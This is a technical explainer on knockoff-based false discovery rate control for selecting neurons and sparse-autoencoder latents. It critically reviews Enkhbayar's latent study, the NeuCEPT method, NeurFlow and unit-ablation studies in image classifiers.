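Suppose 12 variables have the scores 3.1, 2.8, 2.5, 2.2, 1.9, 1.6, 1.2, −0.9, 0.7, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1. The only thresholds that need checking are the absolute values of these scores.

| t | Scores at or below −t | Scores at or above t | Ratio |
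|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 7 | 0.29 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |

At q = 0.2, the threshold is 1.2 and the filter selects seven variables. At q = 0.1, it selects none, because the ratio never falls below 1/7. The numerator is at least 1 even when there are no negative scores, so a target of 10% requires at least ten selections. If a layer had only five critical neurons, the filter would usually select none at that target, however strong their signals.

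Candès and colleagues also describe a version without the added 1, which would select the same seven variables at q = 0.1. Its guarantee is weaker because it applies to the number of false selections divided by the total number of selections plus 1/q. If all seven selections were false, this measure would be 7/17, or 41%, rather than 100%.

### Why the average error stays below the target

Let A be the number of null variables with scores at or above the chosen threshold, and B the number with scores at or below minus the threshold. The share of false selections is

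A / selected = [ A / (1 + B) ] × [ (1 + B) / selected ]

The second factor is at most q because the filter sets the threshold to satisfy that limit. The FDR is therefore at most q if the mean of the first factor is at most 1.

For a threshold fixed in advance, this holds because the signs of the null scores behave like independent fair coin flips. Suppose two null variables have scores whose absolute values exceed the threshold. With probability 1/4, both are positive and A / (1 + B) is 2. With probability 1/2, one is positive and the ratio is 1/2. With probability 1/4, both are negative and the ratio is 0. The average is therefore 3/4. With m such variables it is 1 − 1/2^m, which is always below 1. Without the added 1 in the denominator, the ratio would be infinite whenever all m scores were positive.

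The actual threshold depends on the data, which could invalidate the argument. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, explain that when deciding whether to stop at t, the threshold rule can use the sizes of all the scores, the signs of those whose size is below t, and the number of positive scores among the rest. It can't use which of the rest are positive. Under this restriction, the average of A / (1 + B) remains at most 1.

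The proof makes no assumption about how Y depends on the variables, and it holds for any number of inputs. But it requires the exact joint distribution of the variables. For neurons, this means knowing how all the activations in a layer vary together.

### When the distribution is only an estimate

Nobody knows that distribution for a real network, so researchers have to estimate it. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, worked out how much damage this can do. For each variable they compute a discrepancy, which measures how strongly the data would reveal, to someone who knew the true distribution, which column is real and which is the knockoff. It is zero if the estimate is exact. For any number ε, the FDR is then at most

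q · e^ε + P( the discrepancy of some null variable exceeds ε )

For a target of 10%, the bound is about 11% if all the discrepancies stay below 0.1, and 20% if they reach 0.69.

The discrepancy adds up over inputs, so a small error in the estimate matters more in a large sample. With 512 variables, 4,096 inputs and a target FDR of 10%, Barber and colleagues' formula gives an FDR bound of about 14% if the estimate's likelihood ratios are wrong by up to 0.1%. If they are wrong by up to 1%, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

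These are worst-case figures, because the theorem covers every possible score, including one designed to exploit mistakes in the knockoffs. Barber and colleagues prove that when the discrepancies are small, no bound this general can be much better. An ordinary score, such as a difference in Lasso coefficients, uses much less information about the columns and may be much safer. In simulations with normal variables, Candès and colleagues used a covariance estimate that was off by almost 50% and got nearly the same results as with the true covariance. When the estimate was off by almost 100%, the filter found about 20% fewer relevant variables, but the FDR stayed below its target.

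The error in those simulations came from fitting the covariance too closely to the sample, which makes the knockoffs resemble the originals and the filter conservative. Getting the shape of the distribution wrong may be more dangerous, because Barber and colleagues point to examples with frequent extreme values in which knockoffs that match only the means and covariances fail to control the FDR.

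Neural networks have one advantage here. Estimating the distribution requires activations but no labels, and a researcher can get more of these by running the network on more text. In the normal case, if each variable depends directly on at most k others, Barber and colleagues need the number of unlabelled inputs to be much larger than

n · k · (ln p)²

where n is the number of labelled inputs. For 512 variables, (ln p)² is about 39, so even a small k calls for hundreds of times as much unlabelled text as labelled text. This is a lot for a geneticist recruiting patients but not for someone running a small language model. The theorem also assumes that the estimate does not depend on the data under test, which separate unlabelled text would ensure.

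### When the list depends on the random copies

Knockoffs are random draws, so two runs of the filter on the same data can select different variables. Ren and Barber tested this by running the filter 50 times on 1,840 HIV samples, looking for mutations related to resistance to the drug lopinavir. Many of the 219 candidate mutations were selected in some runs but not in others.

An obvious remedy is to run the filter many times and keep the variables that it selects often. An earlier method of this kind bounded the expected number of false selections, but not the FDR. Ren and Barber restored the FDR guarantee with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against the null. In each run, they give every selected variable the value

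p / (1 + number of W at or below −T)

where T is that run's threshold, and give every other variable zero. They average the values over the runs, then find the largest k for which at least k variables have an average of p / (αk) or more, where α is the target FDR. The final list consists of the variables that reach this level.

In a single run, the expected e-values of the null variables sum to at most p. This condition is slightly weaker than requiring each expected e-value to be at most 1, but it is enough to control the FDR. E-values averaged over runs also satisfy it, even though all the runs use the same data.

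In the earlier example with 12 scores and α = 0.2, each of the seven selected variables gets 12 / (1 + 0) = 12. Imagined repeat runs could each select seven variables with this value, always including the same six and adding each of the other six equally often. The averages would then be 12 for the same six and 2 for each of the others. With k = 6, the requirement is 12 / (0.2 × 6) = 10, so the method keeps those six and drops the rest.

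But if only four variables appeared every time and the other three places rotated among the remaining eight, the averages would be 12 for those four and 4.5 for the other eight. A list of four requires averages of at least 15 and a list of 12 requires at least 5, so the final list would be empty. Ren and Barber found in simulations that averaging loses some relevant variables when signals are weak, but not when they are reasonably strong. They recommend setting the target for the individual runs to half the final target.

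When each analysis of the HIV data used 100 knockoff copies, almost every mutation was either nearly always or nearly never on the final list. The averaged lists were shorter than those from single runs, but a comparison with known resistance mutations suggested that the single runs had a higher share of false findings. Averaging removes only the randomness of the knockoffs, so a new sample of inputs could still change the list.

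### Selecting inputs and selecting latents

Some methods that control the FDR in neural networks select input variables, not neurons. Song and Li (2019), in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*, add artificial inputs to a dataset, train a network, remove the least important inputs and use the surviving artificial ones to estimate the FDR. They repeat this until the estimate is low enough. In four kinds of simulation with 784 inputs, 64 of them relevant, the actual FDR was between 9.7% and 11.4% for a target of 10%. In the hardest of these, the method kept only 23 of the 64 relevant inputs. The method produces a list of inputs, such as pixels or genes, that help to predict an outcome. The network is a tool for finding them and changes at every step, so the list doesn't explain how any fixed network works.

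The 129 features that Enkhbayar selected with knockoffs came from inside a trained network, but they were features of a sparse autoencoder ("latents"), not neurons. The autoencoder had 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Enkhbayar ran the model on 4,096 sentences from film reviews and kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation. A logistic regression with a Lasso penalty used these latents and their knockoffs to predict whether each review was positive or negative. At q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158.

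Enkhbayar built the knockoffs with the formula for normal variables, despite describing the FDR guarantee as free of assumptions about normality. The latents are far from normal. One of the ten highest-scoring latents was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. A knockoff from the normal formula is continuous and almost never exactly zero, so it is easy to tell from the real latent. Barber and colleagues' theorem requires the true and estimated distributions to cover the same values, so it gives no bound here. Enkhbayar also estimated the covariance from the same 4,096 sentences.

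The actual FDR may still be close to 10%. Candès and colleagues applied knockoffs that matched only means and covariances to real genetic data, in which every variable is 0, 1 or 2. They simulated outcomes from a known set of variants so they could count the false selections. The FDR stayed near or below its target. A researcher could run the same check on latents by keeping the real activations, generating artificial labels from a few chosen latents and counting how many others the filter selects.

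The study used a single random seed, so it doesn't show how much the list depends on the particular knockoffs drawn, but its figures allow a rough calculation. Unless there were ties, exactly 11 latents must have scored −0.158 or lower. With 12, the ratio would have been 13/129, just above the target of 0.1, and with fewer than 11, the threshold would have been lower. Each selected latent therefore has an e-value of 512/12, or about 42.7. If e-values were averaged over repeated runs, keeping all 129 latents would require each to average at least 512 / (0.1 × 129), or about 39.7. If the other runs were similar to this one, each latent would have to be selected in at least 93% of them. Checking this would require refitting the regression perhaps 50 times, but not rerunning the language model.

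Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The filter doesn't support the claim about the 75%, because it limits false selections, not omissions. The scores suggest that it missed some relevant latents. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and 180 were zero or negative. If the knockoffs are valid, null latents have about as many positive scores as negative ones, so they account for at most about 180 of the positive scores. That leaves at least 152 relevant latents, give or take about 19. Of the 129 selected latents, around 12 are probably false selections and 117 are relevant, so about 35 relevant latents may be among those that Enkhbayar calls noise.

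In a valid filter, about half of the null latents should have negative scores by chance. The five lowest scores, between −0.445 and −0.297, are therefore not evidence that those latents are special, although Enkhbayar also describes latents with strongly negative scores as "actively misleading".

As further validation, the paper reports that the average score of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average size of the rejected scores. Some gap is inevitable because the filter selected the latents by these same scores. With pure normal noise, the top quarter of the scores would average about twice the size of the rest. The reported ratio is well above that, so there is probably real signal, but the ratio can't show how many of the 129 selected latents are correct.

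Enkhbayar chose the 512 latents without using the labels, so the choice doesn't bias the test. However, a latent now counts as relevant if it adds information about the label given the other 511 latents, rather than the other 32,767. A selected latent might add nothing once a less active latent outside the 512 is known. The 25% likewise applies only to the most active latents of one layer, not to the whole autoencoder.

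The only reported accuracy, 77.4%, was measured on the sentences used to fit the classifier. One passage attributes it to a classifier that used the selected latents, and another to the one that used all 512 latents and their knockoffs. With up to 1,024 coefficients fitted to 4,096 sentences, accuracy on new reviews could be noticeably lower.

The largest gap between the test and the conclusion is that Enkhbayar used the dataset's sentiment labels as Y, rather than Pythia-70M's output. A selected latent therefore carries information about the reviews, but the model might not use it, just as the four-neuron network doesn't use a4. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association doesn't imply causal importance, yet describes the selected latents as genuine computational features. Replacing the labels with the model's own predictions would test for association with the model's output, with no change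 to the filter. Showing that the model uses the latents would still require ablating them, which the study did not do.

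## How NeuCEPT selects neurons with a precision bound

Vu and colleagues applied Model-X knockoffs to neurons, in a method called NeuCEPT, three years before Enkhbayar's study of sparse-autoencoder latents. Enkhbayar nevertheless presents that study as the first application of Model-X knockoffs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how networks compute their outputs. NeuCEPT avoids the largest gap in Enkhbayar's test because its Y is the network's own output rather than the dataset's label.

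NeuCEPT first selects critical neurons in each layer, with a bound on the precision of the selection. It then uses those neurons to sort inputs into groups that the network may process differently, but the bound does not cover this second stage.

### Working back from the output

A researcher who wants to explain "goldfish" predictions runs pictures from that class through the network and records the activations. Y is the logit for goldfish, the number that the last layer outputs for that class. In the last hidden layer, the researcher looks for the set of neurons with the most mutual information about Y. In the layer before, they look for the set with the most information about the neurons just chosen, and so on back towards the input. If S(l) is the chosen set in layer l, and Z(S) stands for the activations of a set S, the objective is

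S(l) = the set S in layer l that maximises I( Z(S) ; Z(S(l + 1)) )

where I is mutual information and S must respect some limit on complexity, such as a maximum number of neurons. Without a limit the whole layer would always be a solution, because adding a neuron never reduces the mutual information.

Vu and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time in the number of neurons. Adding the most informative remaining neuron at each step can miss two neurons that reveal the output only in combination, like the pair in the previous section where the output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

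Using inputs from a single class has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every goldfish picture and 0 on everything else. The classifier may rely on it more than on any other neuron to recognise goldfish, but it doesn't help to predict which goldfish pictures get a higher logit, so by this objective it is worthless. In the four-neuron network, if the researcher collects only positive reviews, every activation is 1, the sum is always 4 and there is no information to find. NeuCEPT's critical neurons are the ones that explain differences within a class. (The examples below use both kinds of review.)

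### Markov blankets in place of the objective

Vu and colleagues look for Markov blankets instead of maximising the objective directly. The Markov blanket of a response T within one layer, written M(T), is the smallest set of neurons in that layer that makes the layer's other neurons uninformative about T once the set is known. The blanket of the neurons chosen in the next layer contains all the information the current layer has about them, so it reaches the highest possible value of the objective.

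The Markov blanket may exceed the complexity limit, though. Suppose the output is the sum of two independent neurons, and a third neuron equals the same sum plus a little noise. The blanket is the first two neurons, but if the limit is one neuron, the best choice is the third, which isn't in the blanket. The blanket is the smallest set that loses no information about the output, so someone who wants the best ten neurons may need a different set.

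Finding blankets exactly is also NP-hard. The layer-by-layer version has a further difficulty because the response in each step is the joint activation of all the neurons chosen in the next layer. With 20 such neurons, each recorded only as high or low, there are 1,048,576 combinations, far more than any realistic sample of inputs could cover.

NeuCEPT avoids this by using the single number Y as the response in every layer. It searches layer 3 and layer 2 separately for the neurons that carry information about Y. Neither search depends on the other, so they can run in parallel. These searches solve a different problem from the original one, and a theorem connects the two.

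### The theorem and its corollary

The theorem states that, in every layer, the blanket of the output lies inside the layer-by-layer solution:

M(Y) ⊆ S(l)

It assumes that each layer depends only on the layer before it. The argument then has three steps.

1. The activations in S(l) determine those in S(l + 1), which determine those in S(l + 2), and so on up to Y. The activations in S(l) therefore determine Y.
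2. Once Y is determined, no other neuron in layer l can add anything about it. S(l) can therefore be trimmed to an irreducible set with the same property.
3. If layer l has only one irreducible set with this property, it is M(Y), so M(Y) lies inside S(l).

The two sets can differ. Suppose a layer has two independent neurons, u and v. The next layer has the neurons u + v and v, and the output is the first minus the second, which equals u. Both neurons in the later layer are in the output's blanket, because both are needed to compute u. The layer-by-layer solution works back from these two neurons and therefore includes both u and v. But the output's blanket in the earlier layer is u alone. The shortcut gives the more sensible answer here, since v cancels out and has no effect on the output.

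The corollary carries over the precision bound. Let M̂ be the set that a knockoff filter returns for layer l when the response is Y, and let q be its target false discovery rate (FDR), so the precision target is 1 − q. The filter limits the average share of M̂ that lies outside M(Y). Because M(Y) lies inside S(l), any selected neuron outside S(l) is also outside M(Y):

M̂ \ S(l) ⊆ M̂ \ M(Y)

where the backslash means "without the members of". The set on the left can't be larger than the set on the right. Dividing both sizes by the number of selected neurons and averaging gives

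average share of M̂ outside S(l) ≤ average share of M̂ outside M(Y) ≤ q

For example, let M(Y) be neurons 1 to 3 and S(l) be neurons 1 to 8, and suppose the filter selects 1, 2, 5 and 12. Two of the four are outside M(Y), but only one is outside S(l), so precision is 50% against M(Y) and 75% against S(l). Recall is lower against S(l), because the selection misses five of the eight neurons in S(l) but only one of the three in M(Y).

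Vu and colleagues call the result an approximation of S(l), which overstates it. The corollary doesn't require M̂ to resemble S(l). The inclusion would still hold if S(l) were replaced with any larger set, including the whole layer, for which precision is always 100%. Even a perfect solver that returned exactly M(Y) would leave out every neuron in S(l) that isn't in M(Y), and an empty selection also satisfies the FDR bound.

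The bound also applies to each layer separately, so the combined list from several layers can have a higher FDR. Suppose that in each of two layers, independently, the filter returns one relevant neuron 90% of the time and 100 irrelevant ones the other 10%. The FDR is 10% in each layer. But in 19% of repetitions, at least one layer returns 100 irrelevant neurons, and irrelevant neurons then make up all or nearly all of the combined list. The FDR of the combined list is therefore almost 19%.

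The assumption about layers fails in some architectures. Most language models add a block's input to its output, so information can bypass the neurons inside the block. Vu and colleagues also tested NeuCEPT on CheXNet, an X-ray classifier. CheXNet is a DenseNet, in which each layer passes its output directly to all later layers in the same group. In such networks, the theorem applies only at points that all the information has to pass through.

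### Almost every neuron or almost none

A trained network is deterministic, so the activations in a layer through which all the information passes determine the output Y exactly. A neuron in that layer is therefore null exactly when the other neurons' activations are enough to calculate Y.

Y is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, plus a constant. If a neuron in this layer has a nonzero weight, however small, and its activation can't be calculated from the other neurons, then Y can't be calculated without it. Training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero. So if no neuron's activation can be calculated from the others, nearly all neurons in the layer are relevant by this definition. The precision bound then holds, but a random list of neurons would also have a precision close to 100%.

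The opposite happens when neurons determine one another. Suppose a layer of 20 neurons receives only ten numbers, and its activation function loses no information. Any ten of the activations are generally enough to recover the ten numbers, the other activations and the output. Every neuron is then null, because the other 19 already determine the output. Each of the 184,756 possible sets of ten neurons is generally a Markov blanket.

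This can happen in real layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7b, each feed-forward block computes the values of 11,008 neurons from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so any neuron is almost certainly predictable from the rest. A narrower layer has the same problem if its inputs vary in fewer independent ways than it has neurons.

When every neuron is null, every selected neuron is a false discovery, so the FDR equals the probability of selecting at least one neuron. A valid filter with a precision target of 0.6 should then return an empty list at least 60% of the time. If it regularly returns long lists, either some neurons aren't null or the knockoffs aren't valid.

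With a finite sample, the filter can detect only fairly strong effects, so its selections may be useful even when nearly all neurons are formally relevant or nearly all are formally null. But the guarantee uses the formal definition, under which selecting a neuron with even a tiny effect counts as correct.

### Three blankets in the four-neuron network

The theorem assumes that the Markov blanket is unique. Vu and colleagues call the conditions for uniqueness very mild and, like others in the field, assume they hold. A standard sufficient condition is that every combination of activations can occur. Duplicate neurons violate this condition because, if a1 and a2 are duplicates, a1 = 1 never occurs with a2 = 0.

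In the four-neuron network, {a1}, {a2} and {a4} are each a blanket of the output, because any one of these neurons reveals h and the other neurons then add no information. A search that returned {a4} would therefore be correct by NeuCEPT's standard, even though the network does not use a4.

The theorem itself fails when an earlier layer is added. Suppose that layer has two neurons, b1 and b2, both equal to h. A solver could return {b1} as the blanket of Y and {a1} as the chosen set in the later layer, then work back from a1 and return {b2}. The blanket of Y, {b1}, is then not contained in the layer-by-layer solution, {b2}. Because b1 can be correct in one formulation but not in the other, the corollary fails too.

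The knockoff filter tests each neuron given all the others rather than choosing among the blankets, and by that test all four neurons are null. The exchange condition also forces each knockoff to be identical to its neuron. In the real data, a1 always equals a2. Exchanging a1 with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution unchanged, so the knockoff must also always equal a2, and therefore a1. The same reasoning applies to a2 and a4, and the knockoff of the constant a3 must be the same constant.

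| Neuron | Belongs to some blanket? | Null given the others? | Valid knockoff | Score W | Does the network use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Yes | Yes | Copy of a1 | 0 | Yes |
| a2 | Yes | Yes | Copy of a2 | 0 | Yes |
| a3 | No | Yes | Constant 1 | 0 | Yes, as a constant |
| a4 | Yes | Yes | Copy of a4 | 0 | No |

If every neuron's copy is identical to it, swapping the two leaves the data unchanged but must still reverse the sign of the neuron's score. Each score must therefore equal its own negative, so all the scores are zero and the filter selects nothing. The FDR bound still holds, but the filter misses every neuron that the output depends on.

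Vu and colleagues anticipated the objection about correlated neurons. They reply that NeuCEPT groups correlated neurons, and that correlation reduces the filter's power without affecting its control of errors. The second point is right for valid knockoffs, as the empty list shows. However, researchers looking for critical neurons care most about power, and the loss of power makes them miss neurons that have duplicates.

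Grouping helps with plain duplicates. If a1, a2 and a4 form one group, the only neuron outside it is the constant a3, so the group adds information and a test of the whole group can detect it. But the result would still include a4. Grouping by correlation won't help with the 20 neurons calculated from ten numbers, because every pair of them could be only modestly correlated even though any ten determine the rest.

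### The bound in practice

The corollary applies to any solver with a precision bound, so NeuCEPT's guarantee is no stronger than the filter's. Nobody knows the true joint distribution of the activations, as with Enkhbayar's latents, so Vu and colleagues had to estimate it.

Using inputs from only one class makes the covariance matrix harder to estimate. ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per class. The last pooled layer of Inception-v3 has 2,048 channels, so its covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from 1,300 pictures without strong assumptions. A better estimate for the goldfish class would require more pictures of goldfish.

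Vu and colleagues also combined the results of 50 runs of the filter. The bound for a single run doesn't automatically hold for combined results, which is why Ren and Barber needed e-values. The corollary applies to the final list only if the combined procedure has its own precision bound.

The targets vary considerably. The filter adds 1 to its count of negative scores, and the last column below follows from this.

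| Network | Precision target | Irrelevant share allowed, on average | Fewest neurons one run can select, unless it selects none |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | 0.9 to 0.98 | 10% to 2% | 10 to 50 |
| Networks for CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.4 to 0.8 | 60% to 20% | 2 to 5 |
| Inception-v3 and CheXNet | 0.6 | 40% | 3 |

A target of 0.4 permits lists in which most neurons are irrelevant, which is looser than "precision guarantee" in the paper's title suggests. The targets are loosest for the larger networks, perhaps because stricter ones would have returned too few neurons to work with. With a target of 0.98, at the strict end, a run must return at least 50 neurons or none. The last hidden layer in LeNet's original design has only 84 neurons, so a list that meets this target can hardly single out a few critical ones.

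The threshold formula printed in the preprint's appendix is missing a minus sign. It compares the number of scores at or above t with the number at or below t, instead of at or below −t. As printed, the ratio can only rise as t rises, so the smallest possible t is always the best, and the filter would select either every neuron with a positive score or none at all. Enkhbayar, who prints the formula correctly, reported 332 positive scores and 180 others. With those scores, the misprinted formula would give a ratio of at least 181/332, or 55%, and select nothing at the 10% target.

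This is probably a mistake in the text, not in the software. If the software had the same error, it would make the selection too cautious and would not cause too many false selections. The published version of the paper repeats the error and keeps the theorem and corollary, but it replaces the preprint's proof of NP-hardness with a reference to a known result about selecting variables by mutual information.

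### Sorting inputs by mechanism

Vu and colleagues use "mechanism" for a hidden variable with a few possible values that determines how the network produces a prediction. The idea is that a network may reach the same answer in several ways, and that inputs processed in the same way produce similar activations. NeuCEPT therefore uses a clustering algorithm to group inputs by the activations of the critical neurons, without using any labels. This step produced the split between single fish and shoals in the goldfish pictures in the first section.

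The theory doesn't guarantee that the activations of critical neurons determine the mechanism, or even make it much less uncertain, although this is the argument for clustering on them. The reason is that a blanket preserves information about Y, not about the hidden variable. Suppose a network classifies digits as even or odd, and one neuron in a layer already equals the final score for "even", while others in that layer record which digit it is. The blanket contains only the first neuron, so clustering on it can't separate the 2s from the 4s.

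To test the clusters, Vu and colleagues needed networks whose mechanisms they knew. They trained networks to recognise the ten digits, then retrained them to classify digits only as "even" or "odd". They did the same with photographs, going from ten classes to "animal" or "object". A network that first learned to recognise 2s and 4s probably still processes them differently before labelling both "even", so they could check the clusters against the original classes.

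The measure was entropy, which is zero if each cluster contains only one original class and rises as the clusters become more mixed. If the five even digits were equally common, random clusters would have an entropy of about 2.3 bits. Vu and colleagues compared NeuCEPT's neurons with those chosen by four attribution methods, which assign each neuron a share of the credit for a prediction. They report that NeuCEPT consistently detected the embedded mechanisms.

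This is good evidence that the selected neurons retain information about the original classes, but weaker evidence about mechanisms, because retraining can leave a network with information it no longer uses, as with a4. The comparison also favors NeuCEPT, which selects neurons for the information they carry, over attribution methods, which select them for their contribution to the output. An attribution method could correctly identify a neuron that drives the answer "even" and still score badly because the neuron responds the same way to every even digit.

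A more practical application is to CheXNet, which looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Of its 2,978 positive predictions, 60.6% were correct. NeuCEPT found a cluster of 150 predictions in which only 36.7% were correct, and another of 180 in which 91.3% were correct. In the less reliable cluster, the false alarms were generally based on parts of the image outside the lungs, according to explanations the model provides.

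These gaps are too large to be sampling noise. For 150 predictions, the standard error around the 60.6% average is about 4 points, so the low cluster is six standard errors below average. Chance would be unlikely to explain that gap even if the researchers had picked the worst of a hundred clusters.

A simpler explanation may be that the clusters partly separate predictions with high logits from those with low ones, since NeuCEPT chooses neurons for their information about the logit. A classifier is usually wrong more often when its score only just passes the threshold, so sorting the predictions by score alone might identify many of the same unreliable cases. Comparing the two methods would show how much the neurons add.

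### Shielding neurons from noise

In their ablation test, Vu and colleagues added noise to the unselected neurons and left the selected ones intact. If accuracy stays high, the selected neurons are sufficient for the predictions even when the others are noisy. The test doesn't show that the network would fail without the selected neurons.

As with any ablation by noise, the result depends on the size of the weights. Suppose a researcher shields one neuron in the four-neuron network and adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each of the other three. Most of the errors are on negative reviews, because the threshold of 2.7 is only 0.7 above the sum for a negative review but 1.3 below the sum for a positive one.

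| Shielded neuron | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| a1 | 81% |
| a2 | 81% |
| a3 | 90% |
| a4 | 79% |

Shielding the constant a3 preserves the most accuracy (97% on positive reviews and 84% on negative ones), because noise in a3 reduces accuracy the most. A selection can therefore do well in this test because it contains neurons with large weights, even if they carry no information.

### Later tests

*Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) selects input variables rather than neurons, as Song and Li do. The method feeds a network both the real inputs and their knockoffs, scores each weight by the largest penalty it can take before training shrinks it to zero, and adds up the scores of each input's first-layer weights. It also deletes low-scoring weights throughout the network to make it smaller. But the false discoveries it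 aims to control are irrelevant inputs, so it gives no error bound for the weights or neurons that remain.

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tests NeuCEPT directly and proposes a competing method. NeuCEPT co-author My Thai is also a corresponding author of this paper. NeurFlow ranks neurons with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as an activation increases from zero to its actual value. The neurons are individual units or, in convolutional layers, whole filters.

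In one experiment, Cao and colleagues took the 50 image patches that activated a target neuron most strongly. They removed random groups of up to 50 neurons from the preceding layer and counted how many of the original patches remained in the target's top 50. A good importance score should predict how much this list changes. In the last ten layers of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, knockoff scores predicted the change poorly compared with the other methods, while integrated gradients were among the best.

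The result is a reason not to rank neurons by causal importance using knockoff scores, but it doesn't test the precision bound. The filter uses the scores to select neurons, and the theory doesn't guarantee that a neuron with twice the score has twice the effect. If Cao and colleagues fitted the knockoffs to the same 50 patches, the sample was also very small for layers with hundreds or thousands of neurons.

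They also compared NeuCEPT and NeurFlow on misclassified images from three classes. They took each method's top 16 neurons in a late layer of ResNet50, grouped them by the visual features they respond to, and masked the two groups most active on the image. For "bald eagle" and "great white shark", masking NeuCEPT's groups had no effect on the predicted probabilities, while masking NeurFlow's groups, which had fewer neurons, changed them substantially. For "bee", masking either method's groups changed the prediction.

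This experiment tests necessity, which shielding does not, and NeuCEPT's neurons failed the test in two of the three classes. Either they carried information that the classifier didn't use, or other neurons could replace them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Three classes are also too few to establish a failure rate, and taking a fixed 16 neurons discards the threshold that the precision bound depends on.

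Cao and colleagues then measured how much the selections overlap, adding NeuronMCT, an earlier method that uses gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the output. They had all three methods select the same number of neurons, so the reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, equals the share of neurons that two lists have in common.

| Methods compared | Shared neurons, ResNet50 | Shared neurons, GoogLeNet |
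|---|---|---|
| NeuronMCT and NeurFlow | 72% | 79% |
| NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT | 48% | 55% |
| NeurFlow and NeuCEPT | 49% | 56% |

NeurFlow and NeuronMCT both use gradients, so their closer agreement is expected and doesn't show that they are right. About half of NeuCEPT's neurons are missing from each of the other lists. Some of these may be false selections, but others may carry information about the output while having little effect on it, and those are correct under NeuCEPT's definition.

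## What happens when other neurons do the same work

When Cao and colleagues masked NeuCEPT's neurons and the classifier's prediction didn't change, either the classifier didn't use those neurons or other neurons could do the same work. In the four-neuron network, a4 is an example of the first case because it is idle, and a1 is an example of the second because a2 duplicates it.

An ablation can look harmless because of duplicates, spare capacity or self-repair. A network with spare capacity has more neurons than its task needs, so some may contribute nothing, alone or in a group. In self-repair, a later part of the network changes its output during the same run, which offsets the ablation. Recording activations helps distinguish these cases. When a researcher zeroes a1, a2 keeps the value it already had, so a2 is a duplicate and the network has not repaired itself.

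### Selective neurons and average accuracy

Many neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class, and researchers long assumed that these neurons did most of the work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three networks, which classified handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. Their "units" are single neurons in the digit network and whole filters in the other two. They scored each unit by

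selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to every class scores 0.

They then zeroed each unit and measured the rise in loss. If the networks relied mainly on selective units, selectivity would correlate strongly with the rise in loss. The correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where selective filters mattered less than the others. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Scoring the units by mutual information with the class gave similar results, which is further evidence that a unit can be informative about the class and still have little effect on the loss. Morcos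 and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that studying them might mislead researchers.

They set filter outputs to zero because replacing them with their means did more damage in the CIFAR-10 network. Sun and colleagues found the reverse for massive activations. These CIFAR-10 filters output zero whenever their input is negative, so zero is probably an ordinary output for them and the mean a less common one.

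### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test and also measured accuracy for each class. One of their networks, an AlexNet, sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a filter that responded to beds lowered its overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

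Such losses barely change overall accuracy. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points, and losing the class completely lowers it by at most 0.27 points. Removing any single filter from the last convolutional layer lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but more than half of the filters, when removed, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

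Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because the worst result is partly due to chance. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images per class. If an ablation changed 5% of the answers at random, with half the changes correcting an answer and half introducing an error, the worst class would lose about 5 points. That is too little to explain losses of 23 or 50 points, though some of the smaller losses may be partly noise.

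Zhou and colleagues agreed with Morcos and colleagues that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the largest loss of accuracy in any one class reasonably well. Both findings can be true because a neuron can be critical to recognising waterfalls and almost irrelevant to the other 364 classes.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended this from single filters to groups. They used a VGG-16 network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each class, they ranked the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt performance on that class, using training images for the ranking and held-out images for the tests. For "ski resort", the top four filters detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

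| Filters removed | Telling ski resorts from other places (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 filters are therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for this class, at least within this layer. On average across classes, removing a class's top 20 filters lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The filters that mattered to many classes also tended to match a nameable object best.

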